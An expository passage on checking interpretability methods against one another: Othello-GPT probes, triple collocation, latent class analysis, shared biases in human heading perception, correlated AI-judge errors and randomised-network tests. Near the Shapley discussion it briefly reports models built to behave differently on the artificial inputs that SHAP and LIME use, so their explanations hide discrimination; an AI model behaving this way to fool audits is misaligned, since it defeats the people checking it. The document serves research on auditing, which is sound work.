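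"Emergent World Representations" uses latent saliency maps for attribution, which score the squares of the Othello board instead of the moves in the input. A square's score is how much the prediction of a move changes when an edit to the activations changes the model's representation of that square. In a model trained on random games, the maps mostly highlighted the squares that made the move legal. The maps rely on the same probes and edits as the paper's intervention experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

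The linear probes could have performed poorly because they were too simple, because the model had no proper representation of the board, or because black and white were the wrong categories. Li and colleagues in effect chose the first explanation and used more flexible probes. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), changed the categories instead. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, so they trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these probes worked.

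Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can read m or t but can't multiply them, so it can't read the disc's colour. The same difficulty arises with the model that represents anger by switching on exactly one of two activations. The new categories also led to a successful prediction, that adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer would be enough to change the model's predicted moves. Li and colleagues had needed a more complicated procedure.

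Later work supports this revision. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also replaced black and white with categories that fit how the model alternates between the two players, and found that a linear probe worked even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. This makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one model, though all seven learned from the same kind of data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing one layer of Othello-GPT has an effect but editing several works better. The paper suggests that the model builds and uses its representation of the board across many layers, so an intervention on a single layer may underestimate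 how much the model relies on it.

A behavioural test from 2024 checks whether a model is coherent, for example whether it allows the same next moves after two different sequences that lead to the same position. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on random games passed, but one trained on human championship games did not. The review therefore distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", in which probes can decode the state of the world, from a strong sense, in which the representation must also be coherent, affect the output and support generalisation.

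"Understanding" raises a similar problem. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello results as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that claim for Othello if "understanding" means only that the model uses its representation of the board. It argues that calling the representation a world model does not justify a broader claim of understanding.

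## Estimating each method's error when there is no standard

The earlier examples assumed each method's accuracy, but the company would have to estimate it. Earth scientists have the same problem with satellites, and epidemiologists with medical tests. Both groups have ways to estimate each instrument's error from the instruments' results alone. No published study appears to have used these techniques to compare probes, attribution methods and behavioural tests, so applying them to the urgency model is only a proposal.

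### Triple collocation

In the 1990s the meteorologist Ad Stoffelen wanted to know how accurately a satellite radar measured wind over the sea. He could compare the radar with buoys and with a weather model's predictions, but both of those had errors too. In 1998 he published a method that estimates the errors of all three sources at once. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012), an NWP SAF technical report on satellite data for weather forecasting, explains the method and lists later uses for wave height, soil moisture, ice drift and rainfall.

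Suppose three sources each give one number per case, and each number is a scaled version of the true value t plus an error:

x = a + b·t + e,

y = a′ + b′·t + e′,

z = a″ + b″·t + e″.

The a terms are constant offsets, the b terms are scales, and the errors e vary from case to case. Assume that the errors are unrelated to the truth and to each other. Two sources can then vary together only because both follow t, so their covariance, which measures how strongly they do so, is

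Cov(x, y) = b·b′·Var(t),

and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying the two covariances that involve x and dividing by the third cancels the other sources' scales:

Cov(x, y) · Cov(x, z) / Cov(y, z) = b²·Var(t).

This is the part of x's variance that comes from the truth. Whatever is left must be error:

Var(e) = Var(x) − Cov(x, y) · Cov(x, z) / Cov(y, z).

Exchanging the letters gives the error variances of y and z.

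In *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012) analyse a simpler version for instruments that already share a scale. This version averages (x − y)(x − z) over all cases, where x, y and z are the three instruments' readings. The true value cancels in each difference, so if the errors are independent, the average product estimates the error variance of x. When the three error variances are similar and the errors follow a normal distribution, the relative uncertainty of the estimate is about √(5/N) for N cases, which is 22% for 100 cases and 10% for 500.

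### Getting one score per message

The company needs one number per message from each method, and all three should estimate how much the anger in that message raised its urgency score. The behavioural number is the difference in urgency score between the angry version and the calm one. For attribution, staff can mark the angry words in each message and add up those words' scores. For the probe, the company can remove its direction from the activations and record how far the urgency score falls, because the probe's raw output only measures how angry the message is.

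The choice of replacement value also affects these error estimates. If integrated gradients uses the calm version of each message as its replacement, its scores must add up to the behavioural difference. The attribution score x and the behavioural score z are then the same number, so Cov(x, z) equals Var(x) and the formula gives both methods an error of zero. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. It compares winds from a neural network with existing satellite winds and weather balloons, but leaves out ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 takes in both the satellite winds and the balloon data, so its apparent error would fall towards zero. For the same reason, the company should use blanks as replacements in this analysis, even though calm phrases are better for other purposes.

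A drawback of using blanks is that the attribution score then measures a slightly different quantity. Triple collocation treats any such difference as error, even if the method computed its own quantity perfectly. The "truth" in the formula is whatever the three scores have in common, which may not be the effect of anger. The effect also has to vary between messages. If anger had the same effect on all of them, the covariances would all be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

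### What happens when errors are shared

Suppose the true effect has a variance of 1, each method has an error variance of 0.5, and all scales equal 1. Each score then has a variance of 1.5. If the errors are independent, each pair of scores has a covariance of 1, and the estimated error variance for every method is 1.5 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0.5, which is correct.

Now suppose that 0.4 of the probe's error variance is an error it shares with the attribution method, perhaps because both respond to deadlines. Each method is exactly as accurate as before, but the covariance between these two rises to 1.4. The estimates become

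behavioural test: 1.5 − (1 × 1) / 1.4 = 0.79,

probe: 1.5 − (1 × 1.4) / 1 = 0.10,

and the attribution method gets 0.10 as well.

| Error variance of 0.4 shared by | Behavioural test | Probe | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No methods | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe and attribution | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The behavioural test appears to have nearly eight times the error variance of the other two methods, although all three are equally good. A company that dropped the method with the highest estimated error would therefore lose the only one whose errors are independent. If all three methods share the error, they all appear to have very little.

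Zwieback and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with the simpler formula. Their three instruments had true error variances of 1, 3 and 3, and the errors of the two noisier ones had a covariance of 1. The expected variance estimate was 2 for all three, so the best instrument looked no better than the others.

When the probe and the attribution method have equal scales, the shared error lowers both of their error estimates by the same amount, so the company can still tell which of the two is noisier. The wind study uses this argument to rank its two satellite products, and it describes their independence as the weakest assumption in its analysis.

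Triple collocation cannot detect a constant error, because it relies on variances and covariances. If every method overstated the effect of anger by 0.1 on every message, none of these would change. It also cannot detect a scaling error that all three methods share. It can show that one method's scores are twice as large as another's, but if all three doubled the real effect, the results would look the same as those from a model in which anger mattered twice as much.

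### Why the data can't test independence

Scores from three methods have six variances and covariances. There are also six unknowns: an error variance for each method and a number for how strongly each method's score follows the truth. Estimating the unknowns uses all six variances and covariances, so none are left to check the assumption that the errors are independent.

The company can still find out how much its estimates depend on that assumption. It picks a value for the shared error of the probe and the attribution method, subtracts it from their covariance, and applies the formula to the result. With the observed covariances from the example (1.4 for that pair and 1 for the others), this gives:

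| Assumed shared error | Behavioural test | Probe and attribution, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

Every row fits the observed scores equally well, so the behavioural test could be the worst method or almost perfect. More messages would not narrow this range. Only knowledge of how the methods work can narrow it, so reporting a table like this is more honest than reporting any single row.

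Occasionally an estimated error variance comes out negative, which is impossible for a real variance. The wind study attributes its negative estimates to small samples and sets them to zero. But an error shared by two methods can also produce negative estimates if one of the two is much noisier than the other. A negative estimate that persists over thousands of messages is a sign that the assumptions are wrong, and setting it to zero hides this evidence.

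### Yes-or-no results

Many methods return a verdict instead of a quantity. The equivalent technique for verdicts is latent class analysis, which treats the true answer as a "latent" (unobserved) variable. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version that estimates each observer's error rates and the true answers together.

Suppose each method judges, for every message, whether anger raised the score. Let π be the share of messages for which it did. Method k says yes with probability sₖ when the true answer is yes (its sensitivity) and with probability qₖ when the true answer is no (its false-positive rate). If the errors are independent, the chance that all three say yes is

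π·s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − π)·q₁q₂q₃.

The other seven combinations of answers have similar formulas. The eight frequencies add up to 1, so only seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, which are π, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved these equations by hand to show where the estimates come from. Their solution depends on the same ratio as triple collocation. If pₖ is how often method k says yes, and Cₖ is the product of its covariances with the other two methods divided by the covariance between those two, then

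sₖ = pₖ + √(Cₖ(1 − π)/π).

A method that agrees closely with the others gets a high estimated sensitivity, because the model assumes that the truth is the only reason for methods to agree. Pepe and Janes write that, with three tests, the validity of the independence assumption "cannot be determined at all from the data".

One check of latent class analysis used three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The analysis estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the true share was 42%. Applying its solution to the published frequencies gives sensitivities of about 84%, 76% and 90%, when the true ones were 66%, 63% and 75%. The tests tended to make the same mistakes, which inflated the estimates of their accuracy. The results suggested classifying people as impaired if at least two tests were positive, but this rule wrongly flagged 42% of people with normal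 hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

The same thing happens in the earlier probability example with the possible confound, if its numbers describe messages instead of claims. With unlimited data, latent class analysis estimates that anger raised the score in 98.6% of the messages for which all three methods give a positive result. The correct figure is 84%. The analysis cannot represent the confound, so it in effect gives the answer for independent errors.

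The equations also have a second solution, in which every yes means no and every method is worse than chance. Ruling it out requires assuming that the methods are better than guessing. This is usually safe for medical tests but less so for attribution methods, some of which did no better than random pixels under remove and retrain. Pepe and Janes raise the more basic objection that a test's accuracy isn't well defined if nobody has defined the disease. A claim such as "anger raised the score" needs a definition for the same reason.

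### Adding populations

Applying two methods to one population of cases is not enough to estimate their error rates, because it gives three free frequencies for five unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them in two populations where the condition is not equally common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six free frequencies and six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population.

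Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is a little surprising, because Hui and Walter suggest that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests hardly fit that description. The patients also came from the study that supplied the sanatorium data, so the check wasn't entirely separate. Veterinary researchers still often use the design, as in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*.

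The company could use complaints as one population and general enquiries as the other. With three methods, it would have 14 frequencies and eight unknowns, which leaves six frequencies for testing the model. But a poor fit could mean that the methods share errors or that their error rates differ between complaints and enquiries. The second is quite likely, since a method that searches for rude words will make different mistakes on each. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, which are language models that grade other AI systems' work. A judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so researchers can't in general measure them on one system and apply them to another.

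### Adding methods

A fourth method also provides something to test. If all errors are independent, the covariances of methods 1 to 4 must satisfy

Cov(1, 2) · Cov(3, 4) = Cov(1, 3) · Cov(2, 4) = Cov(1, 4) · Cov(2, 3).

Say the company adds a method whose errors are independent of the rest, with the same variances as before. The product that pairs the probe with the attribution method is 1.4 × 1, and the other two products are 1. Some methods must therefore share an error, but two explanations fit the data exactly:

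| | Probe and attribution share error | Behavioural test and fourth method share error |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared error | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Error variance of probe and attribution, each | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Error variance of behavioural test and fourth method, each | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A fifth independent method would resolve this if only one pair of methods shares errors. If several pairs might, the company must again rely on what it knows about the methods.

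This ambiguity probably helps explain an odd result for yes-or-no tests. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors. Four tests leave six frequencies spare, and researchers often use these to look for pairs that agree more than the model predicts. Three standard checks for such pairs identified the correct one in only 10% to 12% of datasets, and picked tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 50% to 65%. Checks of the model's overall fit did better, but still detected a problem in only 65% to 74% of datasets. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the tests that shared errors by about nine percentage points, and sometimes by 40.

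More elaborate models account for dependence between tests. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two of them, which both need at least three tests. They replace the assumption of independence with an assumption about the form of the dependence. Pepe and Janes, who advise against latent class analysis in general, cite work by Albert and Dodd which found that the data typically can't distinguish one form from another.

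Comparing methods cannot reveal an error that all of them share completely, however many are compared. Zwieback and colleagues give the example of five instruments, which produce identical readings if all are perfect and also if all make exactly the same errors. M instruments have M(M + 1)/2 error variances and covariances, and comparing their readings can determine only M(M − 1)/2 combinations of these. Four instruments, for example, have ten variances and covariances, of which comparison can determine only six combinations.

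### Experience with AI judges

The closest thing to a trial of these techniques in AI research is recent work on panels of AI judges, where researchers often have the correct answers and can check the estimates against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to nine judges on four datasets. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It misjudged the judges' error rates because their errors were strongly correlated. On AlphaNLI, another of the datasets, it did slightly better than the majority vote.

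Repeated answers from one judge can't replace answers from several judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt it examined. A latent class model that treated these answers as independent gave biased and overconfident estimates. The paper adds one parameter to account for the correlation between one judge's repeated answers, but this doesn't correct for mistakes that different judges share.

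Other papers model the dependence between judges directly. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors that influence all the judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that allowing for correlation only within families of judges isn't enough, because overlapping training data and reused prompts also link judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies how the amount and structure of this dependence affect the strength of a consensus as evidence.

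Hui and Walter warn that treating the best method as the standard makes the others look worse than they are, because the standard's mistakes are counted as theirs. That is true when the errors are independent, but when they are shared, the bias can go the other way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and found that it overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The paper recommends calibrating every pair of judge and model against known answers, which the company doesn't have for anger.

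*Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (2026) comes nearest to interpretability. It combines attributions from several stand-ins for web users' preferences, which nobody can observe, and sometimes gives no answer. It assumes that most of the stand-ins are uncontaminated for each attribution score, but not that their errors are independent. With three methods, the company would need at least two to be uncontaminated for every score, so an error shared by the probe and the attribution method would break this assumption too.

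## How methods come to share a bias, in the senses and in interpretability

Comparing methods can't reveal an error that all of them share, so the company has to ask how its methods could have acquired one. Perception research is a useful comparison. People sense which way they are moving with their eyes and inner ears, which rely on unrelated physics. Experimenters who move people in a chair know the true direction, so they can measure whether the two senses make the same mistake.

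### Vision and the inner ear

In *Direction Specific Biases in Human Visual and Vestibular Heading Perception* (Crane, 2012), ten people sat strapped into a seat on a motion platform. In the inner-ear trials, the platform slid 16 cm in two seconds, either in darkness or with only a small fixed point visible. In the visual trials, the platform stayed still and a screen showed how a field of stars would appear to move during such a slide. After each trial, people turned a dial they could feel but not see to the direction they thought they had moved. The trials covered the full circle in 5° steps.

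With both senses, people overestimated how far to the side they had moved. In the pooled visual data, a movement 28° to the right of straight ahead felt like one of 45°. The bias was larger for vision than for the inner ear in all ten people, and repeating the task didn't significantly reduce it.

*Systematic Biases in Human Heading Estimation* (Cuturi and MacNeilage, 2013) reports a similar pattern with a 13 cm movement and an on-screen arrow instead of a dial. Twelve people did the inner-ear trials, and six did both the inner-ear and visual trials. For forward movements, people using the inner ear overestimated the angle from straight ahead by up to about 6° on average, and they generally overestimated it by more when using vision. The errors of the two senses had a rank correlation of 0.45 for forward movements but only 0.04 for backward ones, so the senses share only part of their bias.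 Still, someone who checked one sense against the other during a forward movement would often find that they roughly agreed when both were wrong.

Both studies suggest a cause in MSTd, a brain area that receives signals about self-motion from both senses. In monkeys, more neurons there respond best to sideways movement than to forward or backward movement. Suppose the brain estimates direction by averaging the neurons' preferred directions, with more weight on neurons that respond more strongly. A toy version has four groups of neurons, which prefer forward, backward, left and right, with β times as many neurons in each sideways group as in each of the others. If a neuron's response depends on the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction, then for a forward movement at angle θ the estimate is

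θ̂ = arctan(β · tan θ).

With β = 1, the estimate is correct. With β = 1.5, a movement at 30° seems to be at 41°. This imbalance would bias both estimates in the same direction even if the eyes and the inner ear worked perfectly.

Cuturi and MacNeilage compared people's errors with predictions that other researchers had derived from more than 800 monkey neurons. The two correlated at 0.89 for vision and 0.74 for the inner ear, although the predicted errors were much too large. The nerve fibres that leave the inner ear have a similar imbalance, so some of the bias could arise before the visual and inner-ear signals meet, and two channels can acquire similar biases without sharing any part.

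Cuturi and MacNeilage suggest that the bias may be useful, because exaggerating small angles makes it easier to notice and correct a drift away from straight ahead.

### Whether the response causes the error

People also answered the visual and inner-ear trials in the same way, by setting a dial. If they turn the dial too far to the side whatever they have sensed, both senses will seem to have the same bias. Crane tested this with trials in which nobody moved and a computer voice gave an angle, such as "45 degrees right", for people to set on the dial. Their errors varied with direction in almost the same way as the visual errors (a correlation of 0.91) and were about half as large. A substantial part of the apparent visual bias may therefore come from the way people point or think about angles. The inner-ear errors matched the errors in the spoken trials less closely.

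Cuturi and MacNeilage instead removed the arrow. Twelve people felt a movement and pressed a button to indicate whether it was clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference direction, such as 45°. The researchers varied the movement to find the one that felt the same as the reference. People again overstated forward angles, by around 10° for the references at 45° and 90°, so the arrow can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers removed the arrow only when testing the inner ear, and people still had to compare each movement with their own idea of 45°, so any distortion in that idea would still affect the results.

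When Crane repeated the experiment with six of the participants, using only directions within 45° of straight ahead, the bias was much smaller and sometimes reversed slightly at the edges of that range. Crane suggests that people learned which directions to expect and adjusted their answers. Most earlier visual studies had also used narrow ranges and had not found the large overestimates. A narrow set of test cases can therefore hide a bias in two methods at once.

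### A contrary result

De Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff (2015), in *Forced Fusion in Multisensory Heading Estimation*, found that physical motion and vision usually led to errors in opposite directions. They moved people in a cabin on a robot arm, or showed them a matching visual scene, and analysed the answers of nine people. They described each person's errors with a formula equivalent to the one above, in which β is above 1 if the person overstates the angle and below 1 if they understate it. Six of the nine people overstated the angle for physical motion, and seven understated it for vision. The median of people's largest errors was 3.0° for physical motion and 6.6° for vision.

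De Winkel and colleagues also used the full circle of directions, so a narrow range can't explain the difference. They suggest the difference may come from their visual scene, which had a wider field of view than in the other two studies and included a ground plane. Each visual experiment had six to ten people, too few to be sure. The inner-ear bias is fairly consistent across the three studies, but whether vision shares it seems to depend on what people see.

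If two senses err in opposite directions, their disagreement warns a cross-check of a problem, and averaging them partly cancels the errors. Errors in the same direction give no such warning and don't cancel. Even a large disagreement may be ignored. De Winkel and colleagues also gave people visual and physical motions that differed by up to 90°. For five of the nine people, the best model always combined the two signals, however much they conflicted.

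### Removing conflict without removing error

When two senses keep disagreeing, the brain can adjust them. In *Contrary neuronal recalibration in different multisensory cortical areas*, Zeng, Zaidel and colleagues (2023) trained three monkeys to report whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. For part of each session, the visual scene and the platform's motion indicated directions that differed by a constant angle, and the monkeys got no feedback about which was correct. In later tests of each sense alone, the inner-ear and visual judgements had shifted towards each other, by averages of 1.43° and 0.91° respectively. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a process that maintains "internal consistency".

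Two senses can agree and both be wrong. If vision overstates an angle by 10° and the inner ear overstates it by 6°, and the two adapt in the proportions measured in the monkeys until the 4° conflict disappears, they will agree on an angle that is still too large.

| | Vision | Inner ear | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the same direction, before | +10° | +6° | 4° |
| Errors in the same direction, after | +8.4° | +8.4° | 0° |
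| Errors in opposite directions, before | −10° | +6° | 16° |
| Errors in opposite directions, after | −3.8° | −3.8° | 0° |

When the errors are opposite, both senses become more accurate. When they are in the same direction, the inner ear becomes less accurate, even though the two senses now agree perfectly. If both had overstated the angle by 8° from the start, there would have been no conflict to trigger a correction. Zeng and colleagues didn't test a shared error, but any process that responds only to disagreement would leave it uncorrected. Correcting it requires outside information, such as from bumping into a door frame.

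Researchers can likewise adjust one interpretability method by hand until it agrees with another. If the attribution scores for angry words don't match the effect of rewriting the message, they can try other replacement values in the attribution method until the two match. This might correct an error in the attribution, or it might give the attribution the same error as the rewriting test. The agreement would look the same in both cases.

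### How exclamation marks can pass for anger

Suppose the urgency score is 0.2 + 0.6e, where e is 1 if the message contains an exclamation mark and 0 if it doesn't. The model represents anger but doesn't use it. In the company's archive, every angry message contains an exclamation mark and no calm one does. The three methods then give these results:

1. For the behavioural test, staff rewrite "I am furious with you! You charged my card twice." as "I am writing to you. You charged my card twice." They change the punctuation without thinking about it, because an exclamation mark would look odd in the calm version. The score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a difference of 0.6.
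2. The probe classifies every message in the archive correctly, but it gives anger and exclamation marks equal weight because they always occur together. Removing its direction from the activations of an angry message removes both, and the score again falls by 0.6.
3. Gradient times input gives the exclamation mark a score of 0.6 and every word a score of 0. But staff have marked "I am furious with you!" as an angry phrase, punctuation included, so the total for angry phrases is 0.6.

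All three methods give 0.6 as the amount anger adds to the score, but anger adds nothing, even though the calculations are correct. The attribution method identifies the exclamation mark, and anyone who looks at the individual scores will see that "furious" has a score of zero. They may still accept the result, because people do use exclamation marks when they are angry.

### Where interpretability methods overlap

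In this example, the methods share their messages and a loose idea of what counts as angry. They can share other things too:

| What the methods share | Behavioural test | Probe | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example messages | The pairs that staff write | The messages that train and test the probe | The messages whose scores the method explains |
| Labels, from people or an AI judge | Which versions count as calm | Which messages count as angry | Which words count as angry |
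| Replacement values | The text that replaces an angry phrase | The activations that remain after an intervention | The blank or zero that stands in for a word |
| Quirks of the model | Its reaction to oddly worded messages | Its reaction to altered activations | Its reaction to missing words |
| Researchers' expectations | When to stop revising the pairs | Which layer to report | Which heat maps to report |

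Methods that have no formula in common can still share a bias if they use the same examples. If the company asks a language model to write a thousand angry messages and a thousand calm ones, any pattern in its writing, such as making the angry messages shorter, will be in the data for all three methods. Prompt format can have the same effect when researchers study whether a model recognises a test.

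The bias from replacement values is shared mainly by attribution methods and the deletion tests used to score them. Interventions on activations can have the same problem, because setting activations to zero may disturb later layers much as blanking out part of the input disturbs the first layers.

A quirk of the model can also make the methods wrongly agree that anger has no effect. In the earlier toy score min(1, a + d), either anger or a deadline is enough for a flag. If every test message states a deadline, rewriting the message, removing a direction that carries only anger, and computing gradient times input will all miss the effect of anger.

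### AI judges

Labelling thousands of messages by hand is slow, so the company might use a language model instead. The same model might also write the calm versions and mark the angry words for attribution. If the model treats exclamation marks as a sign of anger, this bias will affect every method.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found a possible case of two AI-based measures agreeing with each other more than with people. Contreras asked 25 language models to describe their own behaviour in a 300-item questionnaire and collected 2,500 of their answers to ordinary requests. Three AI judges from different developers rated all of these answers on five traits, with no judge rating models from its own developer, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers.

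For responsiveness, a trait that covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges and humans agreed reasonably well with each other (0.59). Someone who validated the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have concluded that it worked. The correlation between the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings remained after adjusting for the answers' length, formatting and use of exclamation marks.

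Contreras calls this result suggestive, and it warrants caution. The difference between the two correlations was significant (p = 0.04) only without correcting for the number of traits tested. For two of the other traits, boldness and verbosity, the self-descriptions matched the human ratings better than the judges' ratings.

The study also reports that the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This difference suggests a bias towards counting words, but most of it could be due to the human ratings being much noisier. Their estimated reliability was 0.31, and the usual correction for this, 0.44/√0.31, raises the human correlation to about 0.79.

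Contreras's general point doesn't depend on these numbers. Using several judges, checking that they agree and reversing the order of the options all reduce errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. Other research has found strongly correlated errors among AI judges, so a panel of them could give the company labels that are consistent but wrong.

### When one explanation method validates another

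Researchers often test a new attribution method by comparing it with an established one. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found 19 that use this kind of check. Some look for agreement among several methods, while others treat one method as the reference, often Shapley values, the game-theory quantity that SHAP estimates.

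Dembinsky and colleagues attribute to Kumar and colleagues (2020) the warning that validating one explanation method with another may pass on shared biases or assumptions, so it provides only limited evidence that either is correct. The source is presumably *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, which argues more specifically that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. If so, a new method could closely match a Shapley-based reference because both have the same fault.

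One problem arises when features are correlated. To calculate Shapley values, researchers have to decide what the model would output if it had only some of the features. One option is to average over the real cases that share those features. In the exclamation-mark example, suppose that half the messages in the archive are angry, so the average score is 0.5. Among angry messages the average is 0.8, because all of them contain exclamation marks. The Shapley values for an angry message are then

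anger: ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(0.8 − 0.8) = 0.15,

exclamation mark: ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(0.8 − 0.8) = 0.15.

Anger gets half the credit although the model doesn't use it. As Kumar and colleagues note, some researchers want this behaviour because it can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. But it misleads a company that wants to know what its model uses. A probe trained on the same archive would also point to anger, for the same reason.

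The other option is to fill in the missing features without regard to the ones present. Anger then gets a value of 0 and the exclamation mark gets 0.3, which is correct here. But like the deletion tests, this approach can give the model inputs unlike any real case. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness in both SHAP and LIME. They built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs these methods use, so the explanations made the models look fair. Someone who used LIME to check SHAP could have found that the two agreed.

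More computation doesn't solve these problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, under the paper's own definition of relevance.

### What researchers expect to find

Kumar and colleagues also describe a field study by Passi and Jackson of a corporate data science team. Managers who were shown one of the team's models immediately judged it useful because some of its most important features matched their business intuitions. Other features were counterintuitive, but these didn't count against the model, and a data scientist explained them by saying that models use "a lot of complex math".

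As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, when a heat map looks wrong, a person can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. A researcher who expects the model to use anger can therefore easily blame the method for an unwelcome result and try again.

Even a little of this affects all the methods. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that each method gives a positive result 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, with independent errors and a prior probability of 0.5. Staff expect the claim about anger to be true, so they repeat any negative test once with new messages and report only the second result. A false claim now passes each test 36% of the time, and all three tests 4.7% of the time instead of 0.8%. The probability that the claim is true after three positive results falls from 0.985 to 0.95, which still looks convincing. But the chance of being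 wrong has more than tripled, and readers can't tell this from the reported results.

### How far the comparison with the senses goes

Errors become shared in a similar way in the senses and in interpretability. Vision and the inner ear detect different physical signals, but the same brain areas receive both, and people report both with the same dial. Interpretability methods can likewise share inputs, such as the messages, or later steps, such as a researcher's judgement about which results to report.

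In one respect, the company is in a worse position than Crane. He knew the true direction of every movement because the platform had a setting for it, so he could measure each sense's error directly. The urgency model has no such setting for anger, so staff who choose the words of two messages still have to judge whether the messages differ only in anger.

But the company can study its model much more thoroughly than Zeng and colleagues could study a monkey's brain. Over hundreds of sessions, they recorded from 361 neurons, a tiny fraction of the brain, and they couldn't return the animal to exactly the same state for a second trial. The company can record every activation in its model, run the same message again with one exclamation mark removed, and copy activations from one run to another. It can also train a new model on data in which anger and exclamation marks vary independently.

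Even so, removing the exclamation mark is easy only for someone who already suspects it.

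## Tests that can expose a shared bias

The company's three methods gave the same wrong result, that anger added 0.6 to the urgency score when it added nothing, and comparing them further would not have revealed the mistake. To find it, the company needs cases where it knows at least part of the right answer independently of these methods. It can run the methods on a model that lacks the property, separate the property from a suspected confound, look for the same result in new settings, or train a model to use a property the company chooses.

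### Running the methods where the answer should be no

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without adjusting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

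*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has similar problems. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so any method that finds a learned property in it is picking up something else. The paper collects earlier studies in which attribution methods, probes and even methods that intervene on activations gave plausible explanations of random networks. In one from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised models' parameters and found that attribution heat maps could still look sensible. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects would look sensible whatever the model had learned, so people can't detect this failure by looking at the map.

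The paper turns this into a statistical test. Let T be a method's score on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy. Researchers randomise the network B times, run the same method on each random version, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

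The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random versions of the network for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random networks only on the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the random versions kept the model's embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

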